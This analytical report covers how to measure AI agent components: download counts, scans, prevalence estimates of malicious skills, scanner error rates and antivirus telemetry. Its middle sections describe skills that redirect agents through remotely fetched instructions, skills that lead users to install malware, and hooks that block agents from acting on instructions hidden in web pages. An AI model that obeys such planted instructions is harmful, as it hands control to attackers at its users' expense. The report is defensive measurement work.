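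Agents may make download counts harder to interpret. A developer's laptop saves packages for reuse, but npm notes that a disposable virtual machine downloads them again. Stein's example of a typical counted use is a developer adding a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine. One developer who starts 50 such machines could add 50 downloads. Downloads of the servers in his study rose from about 80,000 to 14 million a month between January 2025 and February 2026, and some of that rise could reflect more disposable machines rather than more users. Someone who switches on a ready-made connector in Anthropic's Claude app adds nothing to the count. The count also doesn't measure how often an agent calls a tool once it is installed or switched on, which could be thousands of times or never.

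Automated traffic also depends on how often a publisher releases new versions. The security company Tenable tested this by releasing many versions of its own packages on npm. According to Tenable's *Download pumping*, each version averaged between 136 and 158 downloads without any real users. The publishers of the malicious package ambar-src exploited this effect by uploading 724 versions, which helped it reach about 50,000 downloads in three days.

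An observatory could publish a few harmless packages that nobody has a reason to install, then subtract their downloads per version from other packages' counts. This would remove some of the background traffic but not deliberate manipulation, such as when Tenable faked 17,000 downloads in about an hour with an ordinary laptop.

Skill registries have had the same problem. In The Stack's *a backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral clawdbot moltbot*, a researcher named O'Reilly says he raised his own skill's download count to over 4,000 through repeated downloads, which the registry did not check for. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports that ClawHub's developers had left an internal function open to the public, which let anyone raise any skill's count without limit. In June the median ClawHub skill had 515 downloads, so either method could make an unknown skill look popular.

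Downloads are also concentrated. Xiong and Zhang found that the top 1% of ClawHub skills had 21% of all downloads, the top 10% had 47%, and the bottom half had 19%. Real use may be even more concentrated, because bots that download every skill add a similar number to each. A few popular components can determine the overall trend, so the observatory should check those by hand and report results with and without them.

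Popularity is hard to compare across registries. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), which examines 6,309 skill listings, analyses two marketplaces separately because skillsmp shows stars while ClawHub shows downloads. The skills.sh marketplace reports how many times people installed each skill on each host. This is closer to a measure of use, although an installed skill may never run. *Agent Skills* (2026) collected these install counts for 40,285 skills in February.

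npm's counts also cover a shrinking part of the official registry. Between 14 July and 22 August, Afsar found that servers available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7% of the registry, overtaking those available only as local packages. Users of a remote server don't need to download it from npm, so its popularity leaves no trace there.

### Usage studies and internet scans

Labs and platforms can measure use more directly because they have records of what their customers do. Stein compares several of their studies with his download data. The table gives the share of activity related to computing and mathematical occupations.

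| Source | Period | What it counts | Computing and mathematical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing Copilot | January to September 2024 | Conversations | 6.5% |
| Perplexity's browser agent, Comet | July to October 2025 | Queries | 30.4% |
| Anthropic's Claude app | November 2025 | Conversations | 36.0% |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | May 2024 to June 2025 | Use of the chatbot | 36.6% |
| Anthropic's Claude API, for software that calls the model | November 2025 | Use of the API | 51.7% |
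| OpenRouter, a marketplace for models | May to November 2025 | Tokens, the units of text that models process | 58.0% |
| Public agent tools | November 2024 to February 2026 | Downloads | 92.0% |

Download counts probably overstate how much agents do for programmers. Office and administrative work made up 15.1% of use on the Claude API but only 1.1% of tool downloads. Developers often install local packages, while office workers are more likely to use a connector that someone else has set up. In Smithery's own counts, which include remote servers, IT tools accounted for about 80% of use, compared with 90% of downloads from npm and PyPI.

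The comparison is still rough. Copilot's low figure partly reflects a method that spreads general activities, such as writing, across many occupations. Much chatbot use involves no outside tool, and tool calling accounted for only about 15% of tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025. The companies' customers also differ, with the United States accounting for 26% of use on the Claude app but 47% on OpenRouter. A regulator could use these studies to check whether downloads exaggerate one sector, but the studies don't count calls to each component across the ecosystem.

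Internet scans provide another check on registries by looking for remote servers directly. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) gathered possible addresses from eleven sources, including GitHub, package registries and Censys, an internet scanning service. Padilla then contacted each address to see whether an MCP server answered. Four rounds of these checks in July 2026 confirmed 640 servers, whereas Censys had detected more than 21,000 in May.

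Part of this gap arises because Padilla's program counted only servers that returned a successful reply, which left out those that require a login first. Such servers may be common. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* reports that 76 of 179 listed addresses accepted a connection, and 63 of those 76 required authentication. A scan that omits servers requiring a login will undercount the total and overstate the share that is unprotected.

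Padilla also reports that 193 of the 464 servers confirmed in the third round, or 41.6%, had disappeared three days later. Some may have been offline only briefly. An observatory should mark missing servers "unknown" until repeated attempts to reach them fail, or it will mistake short outages for permanent closures. Scans also miss local servers, which have no public address, and can't measure how often agents call the servers that the scans do find.

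### Tools that a public census misses

A company that uses a server to connect an agent to its payroll system has no reason to list that server in a public registry. *Do Not Mention This to the User* does not count private code, skills that people share directly or skills inside companies. Stein notes that tools for higher-stakes work may exist in private deployments, so the missing components could matter more to a regulator than the visible ones.

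Agents can also write their own tools. An agent that has to compare two ledgers might write a short script, run it and delete it, without anyone publishing a component. Stein points out that coding agents also make it easier for people to publish tools, so agents' ability to code could raise or lower the public count. A falling count could therefore mean that agents are doing less, or that they depend less on other people's tools.

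A census can count general-purpose tools but can't show what agents use them for. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with a task on GitHub, which can open the website in a browser, type a command or call GitHub's MCP server. Only the MCP server is a component whose name indicates the task. In Stein's data, tools for open environments such as the web make up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads.

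Stein suggests tracking skills to learn what agents do with these tools. A browser tool needs instructions for a particular job, and people often publish these as skills. A skill for paying invoices on a supplier's website would reveal a use that can't be identified from the browser tool alone. But companies can keep their own instructions private, and a capable agent may work out how to use a website without any. A published skill also doesn't show that an agent ever followed it.

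Stein proposes skill tracking as future work. An observatory could test it by sorting skills by sector and comparing the results with a platform's usage records for the same months. If finance accounted for 5% of skill installations but 15% of the platform's agent activity, installations would be a poor measure of how much agents are used in finance. They might still be an early sign of new uses, which the observatory could check by comparing when a type of skill first appears with when the matching activity first appears in the platform's records.

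Data from hosts would fill more of the gap. A host passes on calls to both private and public tools, and it can record that an agent ran a script. The purpose of an agent's actions is harder to determine. Perplexity's study lists the sites that its browser agent visited most, such as google.com, but Stein observes that this doesn't reveal which actions the agent could take there. To tell whether an agent paid an invoice or only read it, an analyst may need the user's request or the contents of the page, which are among the most private records a host has. Labs can publish totals instead, as Anthropic does when it classifies conversations by occupation. These totals still exclude activity on other companies' hosts and activity by agents that a business runs entirely on its own computers.

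For some questions, it would be easier to count the results of agents' actions than the components they use. Stein suggests monitoring what agents do in outside systems, including payment networks. A payment company records a transfer whether the agent used an MCP server, a script or a browser. But it may not know that an agent was responsible, because an agent using a customer's browser and login can look just like the customer. The company could count agents' transfers reliably only if the agents or their hosts identified themselves.

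## Identifying harmful components and knowing the error rate

Published estimates of how many agent skills are malicious range from about one in 600 to one in five. An observatory would have to explain either figure at length to a regulator, because the studies define harm differently and confirm it to different standards. Most of the studies also rely on scanners, software that inspects a component and labels it clean, suspicious or malicious. When malicious components are rare, even a scanner with a modest error rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

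### Powerful, vulnerable, badly documented or malicious

A skill that helps an agent handle email, for example, is powerful if it lets the agent read a whole mailbox and send messages. It is vulnerable if a mistake in it, such as writing the mailbox password to a log, gives attackers an opening. It is badly documented if its description doesn't mention that it also copies the user's contacts to an online address book. It is malicious if its author designed it to steal the mail. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) also makes intent part of its definition of a malicious skill. One skill can have several of these problems, and each has its own remedy: tighter permissions, a repair, a better description or removal.

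About half of the 6,309 skill listings in *Beyond Maliciousness* showed signs that they could run commands, and seven in ten had at least one sensitive ability, but only about one in twenty received a threat verdict. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that uses a desktop app's login to copy meeting notes to the user's own files. NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner gave it a risk score of 100, compared with an average of 22 for clean skills. The registry still judged it clean because the skill discloses what it does.

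Vulnerable skills are also common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found vulnerable patterns in 8,126 of 31,132 skills (26.1%), using a detector whose flags were right 86.7% of the time. One widely used example is the skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It has a serious weakness, even if the operator never abuses it, because it tells agents to check the site regularly and download new instructions. Whoever controls the site could therefore redirect the agents of 1.5 million users.

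Bad documentation may be the most common problem. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compared the declared capabilities of 49,943 skills with what their code and instructions could do, and found at least one mismatch in 80% of them. A classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to oversight and the rest to bad intent. Even trusted developers make such omissions. Koc and colleagues mention that a known OpenClaw maintainer wrote a skill for controlling a Roku television device without properly disclosing that it also accepted commands through Telegram.

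It is harder to decide what counts as "malicious". ClawHub gave that label to a browser skill that openly promotes ways around websites' bot detection, although it would harm the websites rather than the person who installs it. In its threat report for the first half of the year, the antivirus company ESET (2026) counts some skills for attacking company networks as malicious, while noting that authorised security testers use the same tools. The report also lists as malicious a skill that scores videos with the user's Google Gemini key, because its author could later change it to steal the key. In the spring, ESET had described what appears to be the same skill as a grey area. An observatory should label tools for attacking others separately, and it shouldn't call a skill malicious because of what a future version might do.

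Mixing these categories can inflate the number in a headline. Snyk (2026), a security company, announced its study of skills under a title that mentions 1,467 malicious payloads. The technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), gives 1,467 as the number of skills with a non-critical security issue, such as careless handling of passwords. It lists 534 skills with a critical issue and 76 that the researchers confirmed as malicious.

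### How common malicious skills are

*Do Not Mention This to the User* gives the lowest estimate. University researchers searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and ran the 4,287 candidates they found in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and keys. Of these, 762 produced a warning sign, such as a connection to an undocumented website. Two researchers examined all 762 and confirmed a skill only if both thought it was at least probably malicious, which left 157. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, such as password managers and programs for testing security.

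The other estimates rest on less demanding checks or on fewer details about them.

| Study | Skills examined | Date | Labelled malicious | Meaning of the label | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 from two registries | January 2026 | 157 (0.16%) | Harmful behaviour with signs of intentional abuse | Test run, then two reviewers |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 from ClawHub | 31 May 2026 | 206 (0.31%) | The registry's verdict, which covers some tools for abusing others | Automated review by a language model |
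| ESET | Nearly 900,000 from popular repositories | March to May 2026 | Over 3,000 (about 0.33%) | Skills that ESET blocks, including some attack tools | ESET's own analysis |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | 3,984 from ClawHub | Early February 2026 | 76 (1.9%) | Malware, data theft and similar attacks | Manual review of some of the flagged skills |
| Wu and colleagues (Palo Alto Networks) | 49,943 from OpenClaw's registry | Early 2026 | 4,397 (8.8%) | A classifier's prediction of bad intent | None |

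Different standards of confirmation explain much of the gap between 0.16% and 8.8%. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill*, the Palo Alto Networks summary of the Wu study, describes flagged skills as candidates for review. Two people checked 150 of the mismatches and, where they could decide, mostly agreed that the skill had the ability in question. But they didn't check the labels for intent, so the error rate of the 8.8% figure is unknown.

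The 157 confirmed skills are a minimum. The researchers reviewed a tenth of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks the test runs had missed. At that rate, the full 4,130 would include about 80 more attacks. Most of the sample also contained behaviour that never ran during the test, so its purpose remains unclear.

Even confirmed labels can be wrong. Wu and colleagues tried to collect the 157 skills for their own test and could retrieve only 56. They discarded 12 of those as possibly mislabelled because they found nothing malicious when they ran and read them. The publishers may have removed the malicious content before the skills were retrieved, but nobody can tell without the original files. The registries' removal of all 157 is weak support for the labels, since a registry may remove a skill simply because researchers reported it.

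The choice of skills to examine matters as much as the method. In March, ESET had scanned 60,000 skills and labelled about 600 (1%) malicious. By May, it had scanned 15 times as many and found five times as many malicious ones, so the share had fallen to a third of a percent. The rising count could be mistaken for a growing threat, or the falling share for a shrinking one, when both could result from ESET scanning more repositories.

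The measured share of malicious skills also depends on when it is measured. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by Koi that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, a count Koi later raised to 824. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco estimate from March that one campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry, which implies a total of about 4,000 skills. The same 800 would be 1.2% of the 65,175 skills listed in June, even if ClawHub had removed none of them.

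A few attackers can also account for most of the malicious skills counted. One attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 confirmed skills. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. Snyk counted copies under new names separately. An observatory should therefore publish the number of malicious skills, the number of publishers behind them, and the number of families of near-identical copies, because 300 copies of one attack need a different response from 300 unrelated attacks.

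Snyk, ESET and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products and promote their own scanners alongside their findings. Koc's co-authors include staff of NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners they compare, and of the OpenClaw Foundation, whose registry they study. Commercial interest gives a company a reason to prefer an alarming headline, but it doesn't explain the whole spread in the reported shares, since ESET's share is only about twice the university researchers'. None of the shares measures how many people installed a malicious skill. Measuring that requires data from users' machines.

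### The audit of ClawHub's scanners

Xiong and Zhang tested the three scanners whose results appear on ClawHub's listings. One uses a language model, another uses static analysis (searching code and text for known patterns without running them), and the third, VirusTotal, combines the results of many antivirus engines. All three had a result for 61,990 of the June listings. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these skills, but all three flagged only 446. Nearly all the flags meant "suspicious" rather than "malicious." The language-model scanner labeled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious.

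Disagreement between scanners doesn't show which one is right. To find out, Xiong and Zhang needed human judgements of the exact files the scanners had checked. Only 276 listings qualified, because every file in the latest version had to match the copy saved in March. Xiong and Zhang sampled 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had. Two people with five and seven years of experience labelled each skill independently, without seeing the scanners' results, and then resolved their disagreements. They flagged 69 of the 180.

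A flag from these reviewers means that a skill raises a definite concern that a person should look into, for example about privacy, money or damage to data. It does not mean that the skill is malicious, and the reviewers didn't flag skills just for being powerful.

The audit reports three rates for each scanner. Sensitivity is the share of skills needing review that the scanner flagged, specificity is the share of the other skills it did not flag, and precision is the share of its flags that the reviewers agreed with. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

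| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% (53–70) | 81.28% (76–87) | 67.40% (56–78) |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (17–27) | 95.38% (92–99) | 74.84% (57–92) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19–31) | 84.54% (81–88) | 50.74% (39–63) |

The most sensitive scanner missed almost four in ten of the skills that needed review. Reviewers had concerns about 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed, so passing all three is weak evidence that a skill is safe. These rates apply only to the pool of 276 skills, less than half a percent of the registry, and to skills that hadn't changed since March. Newer skills may be easier or harder to judge.

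Malware detection rates could be very different. Koc and colleagues report that SkillSpector, which also uses a language model, flagged 75.3% of the skills that ClawHub's automated review labeled suspicious, but only 14 of the 206 that the review labeled malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206, and 50 of them passed all three scanners in the study.

Vendors' own tests can look much better than this audit. Snyk reports that its critical-level detectors caught 90–100% of its confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 popular ones. But its researchers had found the malicious skills by reviewing what the detectors flagged, so the test could not include any skill that every detector missed. Zero false alarms in 100 skills is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a scan of 3,984 harmless skills would produce about 120 false alarms,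 more than the 76 malicious skills Snyk confirmed. Popular skills are probably also the least likely to set off an alarm.

### Why most malware alarms could be false

Suppose ClawHub used the language-model scanner to look for malware among its 65,175 June listings. If ESET's share of 0.33% held there, about 215 would be malicious and 64,960 would not. With the audited rates, the results would be:

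- True alarms: 215 × 0.6106 = about 131
- False alarms: 64,960 × (1 − 0.8128) = about 12,160
- Malicious skills missed: about 84

Only about 1% of the flags (131 of roughly 12,290) would be right. Reviewing each flag for ten minutes would take one person more than a year of full-time work.

This calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of the scanner, because the audited rates are for skills that need review and the 0.33% is for malware. A scanner may well detect the two at different rates. If it caught only 6.8% of malicious skills, as SkillSpector did in the Koc data, there would be about 15 true alarms, and the number of false alarms would stay the same.

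The same scanner's precision was 67% in the audit because about 39% of the skills in that pool needed review. Precision depends on how common the target is. The general formula, with p as the share of skills that are malicious, is:

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

If p is 8.8%, as Wu estimates, about 24% of flags would be right, but if it is 0.16%, as *Do Not Mention This to the User* reports, only about 0.5% would be. How far to trust a flag therefore depends on which estimate of prevalence one accepts. At a prevalence of 0.33%, the scanner would need a specificity of about 99.8% for half of its flags to be right.

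An observatory also can't estimate the amount of malware by subtracting the expected false alarms from the total flags. Given the audit's interval for specificity, there could be about 8,600 to 15,500 false alarms. That range of 6,900 is 32 times the number of malicious skills in the example. Scanners help people decide what to examine first, but a prevalence estimate has to come from confirmed cases and a random sample of the skills the scanners didn't flag.

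### Confirming, labelling and publishing a finding

An observatory should first add to its census record every file of the flagged version and the name, version and date of each scanner that examined it. Otherwise a later dispute could end like the one over the 12 discarded skills. It should then rank the flags by how much harm the component could do and how many people might use it, so that reviewers don't spend the year working through 12,000 flags in the order they arrived.

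Reviewers can often explain why a skill was flagged by looking at the surrounding project. A command that looks suspicious on its own may be normal in a server management tool. *Context Matters* (2026) scores flagged skills on whether their stated purpose fits the surrounding code and on the project's age, activity and popularity. Context should only affect how soon a skill is reviewed, however, since a respectable project can still contain a malicious file.

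If a concern remains, the observatory should run the component in isolation with fake credentials, and two people should judge the results separately. A malicious label should require both harmful behaviour and evidence of intent, such as concealment or the theft of data the task doesn't need. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, the reviewers settled nine disagreements only after getting more evidence, such as recordings of network traffic that showed stolen credentials leaving the machine. Findings are also worth a final check against the component's files. The lead reviewer for *Beyond Maliciousness* rejected a plausible report that a skill was fingerprinting the user's device, because the "fingerprint" was a random number generated on that device.

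Koc and colleagues suggest that human reviewers record separate facts about a skill, including its purpose, its behaviour, its privileges and where it sends data, before reaching an overall verdict. This would let an observatory mark the same skill as powerful and badly documented without implying that it is malicious. Each finding also needs a status that tells readers how strong the evidence is. One workable scheme would be:

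| Status | Evidence | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | A scanner's result | Reviewers |
| Under review | A specific concern that a person has identified | Registry and hosts in confidence, if harm may be continuing |
| Confirmed | Two reviewers' agreement about a saved version | The public, with the component's name and version |
| Not confirmed | An innocent explanation, or too little evidence of harm | The publisher, if the observatory had contacted them |
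| Unknown | Missing files or a failed test | The public, as a total only |

The confidential warning matters because a host may reasonably block a component at a 20% probability of harm, as in the earlier example of the browser tool, but an observatory that published accusations at that probability would be wrong four times out of five. *Beyond Maliciousness* names no flagged listing before human review. Its system raises a skill's severity automatically in most cases but holds every reduction for a person to check, so that an error is less likely to hide a real threat. That rule is sensible for a private queue, but in a public list an increase can damage an innocent developer, so a person should approve changes in both directions.

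Wu and colleagues recommend an appeal process to limit the harm that false alarms do to legitimate developers. An observatory should normally show publishers the evidence before naming their component, unless a warning would help an attacker or prolong the harm. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal within a fixed time. If the appeal succeeds, the correction should go to everyone who received the original finding, because hosts may have copied the label into their own blocklists. Successful appeals also provide data about errors, but only for publishers who appealed.

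Published totals should come with the number of skills examined, the dates, the registries, the definition of each label and the method of confirmation. They should also include an estimate of what the process missed, which requires people to read components that were not flagged. For *Beyond Maliciousness*, reviewers read 140 such listings in full and found no missed threats. Even so, up to 2.1% of unflagged listings could be threats, which is more than six times ESET's estimate of the share of skills that are malicious. The reviewers would have had to read about 900 unflagged skills and find no threats to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than 0.33% are malicious.

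Error rates go out of date as components, attackers and scanners change. Xiong and Zhang advise registries to record the version of every model and threshold they use and to recheck their calibration after the mix of skills shifts. An observatory could do this every quarter and whenever it replaces a scanner, using both a fixed set of old cases and a fresh random sample. The old cases would show whether the new scanner behaves differently, and the fresh sample would show whether it still works on current components. If near-identical copies of a malicious skill appear in both the training and test data, a scanner can score well by recognising attacks from its training data. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a test that avoids this by keeping each family of malicious skills entirely in one set or the other.

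## Collecting data from users' machines: malware telemetry

Reviewers who confirm that a component is malicious still don't know how many machines it has reached. Antivirus companies can find this out for ordinary malware because the software on their customers' computers checks new files against a central database. Security companies could count installed MCP servers and skills the same way, and a few security products have begun to do this.

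### How antivirus software counts sightings

Suppose a customer downloads a program that the antivirus software hasn't checked before. A typical product then works in five steps:

1. It computes the file's hash.
2. It sends the hash to the company's servers, which look up the file's reputation. The score can depend on how many other machines have the same file.
3. If the company has no record of the file, the product may upload a copy for analysis, depending on the customer's settings.
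4. The servers return a verdict, and the product allows the file, warns the customer or blocks it.
5. The company stores the time, the hash and an identifier for the machine, often with its country.

The company can combine these records to learn when a file first appeared, how quickly it spread and where. For postmark-mcp, a count of machines with version 1.0.16 would have been better evidence of its spread than an estimate based on downloads. The count alone would not have exposed the theft, because it is not suspicious for an email tool to be widely installed.

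VirusTotal, by contrast, has only the files that people, companies and registries choose to submit. It checks each file with about 70 antivirus engines and shares the results with the security industry. Many of the files never reached a victim. Malware authors even submit their own work to find out whether antivirus products will detect it.

### Submissions compared with sightings

*A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) compared a year of submissions to VirusTotal with records from tens of millions of Windows machines belonging to one antivirus company's customers. In the final month, the customers' machines looked up 686.5 million different files, 17 times as many as VirusTotal received. But VirusTotal received far more malware. At least four antivirus engines flagged 14.8 million of its files, while the company's product raised alerts for 1.9 million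 files.

The two sources had little malware in common. Only 1.2% to 1.8% of the malicious files on VirusTotal also appeared on customers' machines, depending on how many engines had to flag a file for it to count as malicious. The company had also detected 11.9 million malicious files that were missing from the year's VirusTotal submissions. Van Liebergen and colleagues looked up a random sample of one million of these and found that 89% had never been submitted.

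The number of files in a malware family is a poor measure of how many people it affects. The largest family on VirusTotal, Berbew, had 19.4 million files but was on fewer than 2,000 of the customers' machines. Dotsetupio, a family of unwanted software, had only 198 files that appeared in both sources but was on 1.1 million machines. None of the ten largest families on VirusTotal was among the ten most common on the machines. A count of malicious skills in a registry could mislead a regulator in the same way, because 300 copies that nobody installed do less harm than one malicious skill with 10,000 users.

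VirusTotal can still provide early warning. Of the new malware in both sources, 39% appeared on VirusTotal first. The typical file reached VirusTotal 4.4 hours after it reached a customer, but 12% took at least three months.

### Finding old attacks in Symantec's records

Symantec, then the maker of Norton Antivirus, let outside researchers work with this kind of data through its Worldwide Intelligence Network Environment (WINE) programme. According to the company's 2011 slides, *WINE*, academics requested access by proposing a project, and the threat reports came from 75 million machines.

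The best-known result concerns zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws before they become public. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) used two sets of WINE records. One contained 225 million detections of known threats. The other contained 32 billion reports about roughly 300 million programs, suspected or not, that customers had downloaded to 11 million machines since February 2008.

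Bilge and Dumitras started with flaws that were already public and found the Symantec virus signatures for malware that exploited them. They took the hashes of the malicious files from the detection records and looked them up in the older download records. If a customer had downloaded one of the files before the flaw became public, the researchers had found a zero-day attack.

The paper identifies 18 flaws that attackers exploited before the flaws were disclosed, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure. The paper gives an average of 312 days, but the dates it lists for the 18 flaws average about 360 days. Both figures may be too low, since some attacks could have begun before the records did.

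Catching these attacks required a very large sample. Eight of the 18 appeared on three or fewer of the 11 million machines. If an attack reached three machines, a random sample of 100,000 would have had less than a 3% chance of including any of them. An observatory that wants to study rare, targeted attacks through agent components therefore needs data from a large security company or host maker, because a panel of volunteers would be too small.

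The method also found only seven of the zero-day attacks that Symantec's analysts had reported for those years. The paper gives the analysts' total as 31, although its yearly figures add up to 43. Some of the missed attacks came through websites, and others used malware that changed its code, and therefore its hash, from one victim to the next. The download records covered only programs, so the method couldn't find attacks hidden in documents, such as the one used to breach the security company RSA in 2011.

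That last gap matters for skills, most of which are plain text. If a security company records only executable files, researchers cannot trace a malicious skill to its first victim. The company would need to store the hash of every skill file and server package, including those that look harmless, because nobody knows in advance which ones researchers will need to trace.

Field data can also show how quickly people fix a known problem. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) used five years of WINE data from 8.4 million machines to study how patches for 1,593 flaws reached users. A similar study of agents could measure how long a malicious server stays on people's machines after a registry removes it. No public source recorded how many copies of postmark-mcp remained in use after its developer deleted it from npm.

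### How much AI-linked malware reaches real machines

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, makes a similar comparison. It covers 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way, from programs that imitated an AI brand to malware that ran as an agent. Only 12 had appeared on machines with Palo Alto Networks' endpoint product. The other 97% or so existed only on VirusTotal and in sandboxes, the isolated systems where analysts run suspicious files. McBroom concludes that most of the samples were demonstrations, security tests and researchers' submissions, and that real attacks are a fraction of what public collections suggest.

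The result is good evidence that the number of samples is a poor measure of danger, but weaker evidence that attackers use AI-linked malware less than other malware. Twelve out of 405 is 3%, slightly more than the 1.2% to 1.8% overlap that van Liebergen and colleagues found for malware in general. The comparison is rough because the companies, years and selection of samples differ, but a low overlap with one company's customers appears to be normal. The other 393 samples may have reached people who use different security products. The 405 samples were also malware files, so the result doesn't measure how many malicious skills or MCP servers people have installed.

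### Missing machines and changing labels

An antivirus company has data only from its customers, and often only from those who agree to share it. Bilge and Dumitras consider this the main threat to their results, since people who buy security software may also be more careful. For agent components, the difference between companies and homes could matter more. Suppose a security company finds a server on 600 of 1,000,000 office machines and 300 of 100,000 home machines. The overall rate in its data is 0.08%. If half of all machines that run agents are in homes, the real rate is closer to 0.18%, the average of 0.06% and 0.3%.

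An observatory can correct for this kind of imbalance if the security company reports each group separately and someone knows the groups' true sizes. It can't correct for people who have no security product, or for developers who turn theirs off because it slows their work.

The labels are also unstable. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), had 65 VirusTotal engines rescan 14,423 new files every day for about a year. More than half of the changes in an engine's label reversed the next day. Even after day 50, only 9% of files kept the same label from every engine until the end of the study. Most changes followed an engine update, but about 15% occurred between two scans by the same version, and Zhu and colleagues could not explain them.

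Combining engines gives steadier labels. Zhu and colleagues labeled a file malicious only if a minimum number of engines flagged it, and these labels rarely changed when the minimum was between 2 and 39. Steady labels can still be wrong, and some engines tend to change their labels together, so flags from five engines may not be independent evidence.

The engines on VirusTotal also differ from the products people install. Zhu and colleagues tested 36 vendors' desktop products offline on ransomware they had disguised. On average, a desktop product and the same vendor's VirusTotal engine gave different verdicts on about 25% to 29% of these files. So a VirusTotal verdict doesn't show whether a customer's own software would have blocked the file.

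Changes in how a scanner labels skills can create false trends. Suppose a company labels 100 installed skills malicious in March and 150 in June. If the June scanner would have flagged 140 of the skills installed in March, the real increase is 10, not 50. An observatory should keep each skill's hash and original label, then relabel the whole series with the newest scanner before it publishes a trend.

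Long studies also depend on a company's continued cooperation. Bilge and Dumitras used Symantec's public descriptions of each threat to link virus signatures to software flaws. According to Broadcom, which now owns Symantec's business products, the company stopped publishing these descriptions on 1 January 2020. A researcher who wanted to extend the study past that date would need another way to link signatures to flaws, even with full access to the telemetry. An observatory should therefore copy reference data as well as components, and avoid relying on one company's programme for a long data series.

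### What security products record about agents

Security companies have started to list and monitor agents. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview in which its Defender software finds more than 25 types of local agents and MCP servers on company-managed computers. Microsoft's documentation names Claude Code, Cursor, ChatGPT's desktop app and OpenClaw, among others. Defender records which user has which agent on which device, along with the local and remote MCP servers in the agent's configuration. If one person runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, Defender lists a single agent.

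Companies can already use these records to count installations. A query on KQL Search, a site for sharing searches of Microsoft's security data, counts the devices on which each MCP server appears, grouped by name, type and address. Antivirus companies make the same calculation using file hashes. The query includes neither a hash nor a version number, so it couldn't distinguish the malicious release of postmark-mcp from the harmless ones before it. An observatory would need the package's hash and version as well.

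Microsoft's documentation doesn't mention skills, but an endpoint product could record them by hashing each file in the known skill folders. This would work well for skills that people install and don't modify. A customised copy would have a new hash and look like a component that exists on only one machine, so rarity would be a poor warning sign. Van Liebergen and colleagues cite earlier research in which 94% of files in antivirus telemetry appeared on a single device, and 80 of these were harmless for every malicious one. Companies' in-house skills and servers would probably add many more rare but harmless files.

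Calls are harder to record than installations. Defender's runtime protection uses hooks, points at which a host lets another program inspect what the agent is about to do. This protection can stop an agent from acting on malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file. But it works only with hosts that offer hooks, and Microsoft lists just two, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. For other agents, an endpoint product has to infer activity from the running programs and the connections they open.

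Canale and Soulis tested how well this works. They built 12 artificial agents and compared them with "behavioural twins", programs that run commands and contact an online service as an agent does, but don't use a language model. Two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. Canale and Soulis's detector flagged none, because it also checks whether the service belongs to an AI provider. It detected every agent in most of the five runs, but the test used only one workstation and is too small to give a general error rate.

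The detector runs once an hour, and each scan caught intermittently active agents about a third of the time. If scans were independent, eight of them would have a 96% chance (1 − (2/3)⁸) of finding such an agent. But every scan could miss an agent that starts at the same minute each hour. Periodic scans are adequate for counting agents that people use regularly, but not for counting calls.

### VirusTotal's work with OpenClaw

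VirusTotal began analysing OpenClaw skills early in 2026. By 2 February, it had examined more than 3,016 and found hundreds with malicious characteristics, including 314 from one publisher (VirusTotal, *From Automation to Infection*, 2026). One of that publisher's skills, "Yahoo Finance", contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it, but its instructions told the user to download and run a program from elsewhere. On a Mac, this led to malware, recognised by 16 engines, that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

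OpenClaw then made VirusTotal part of its publishing process. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs each new skill into a single file in a standard way, so that identical contents always produce the same hash. It looks up the hash on VirusTotal and uploads the file if VirusTotal has no earlier AI analysis of it. Google's Gemini model then analyzes the skill's instructions and scripts and describes what they do. ClawHub approves skills that Gemini classifies as benign, adds warnings to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily.

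The AI analysis is essential because most skills contain little that signatures could match. Koc and colleagues found that only 10% of ClawHub's skills included any code files. The daily rescans may find nothing new if the developer of a skill like "Yahoo Finance" replaces the program it tells users to download, because the skill package itself doesn't change. OpenClaw acknowledges that a clean result doesn't mean a skill is safe.

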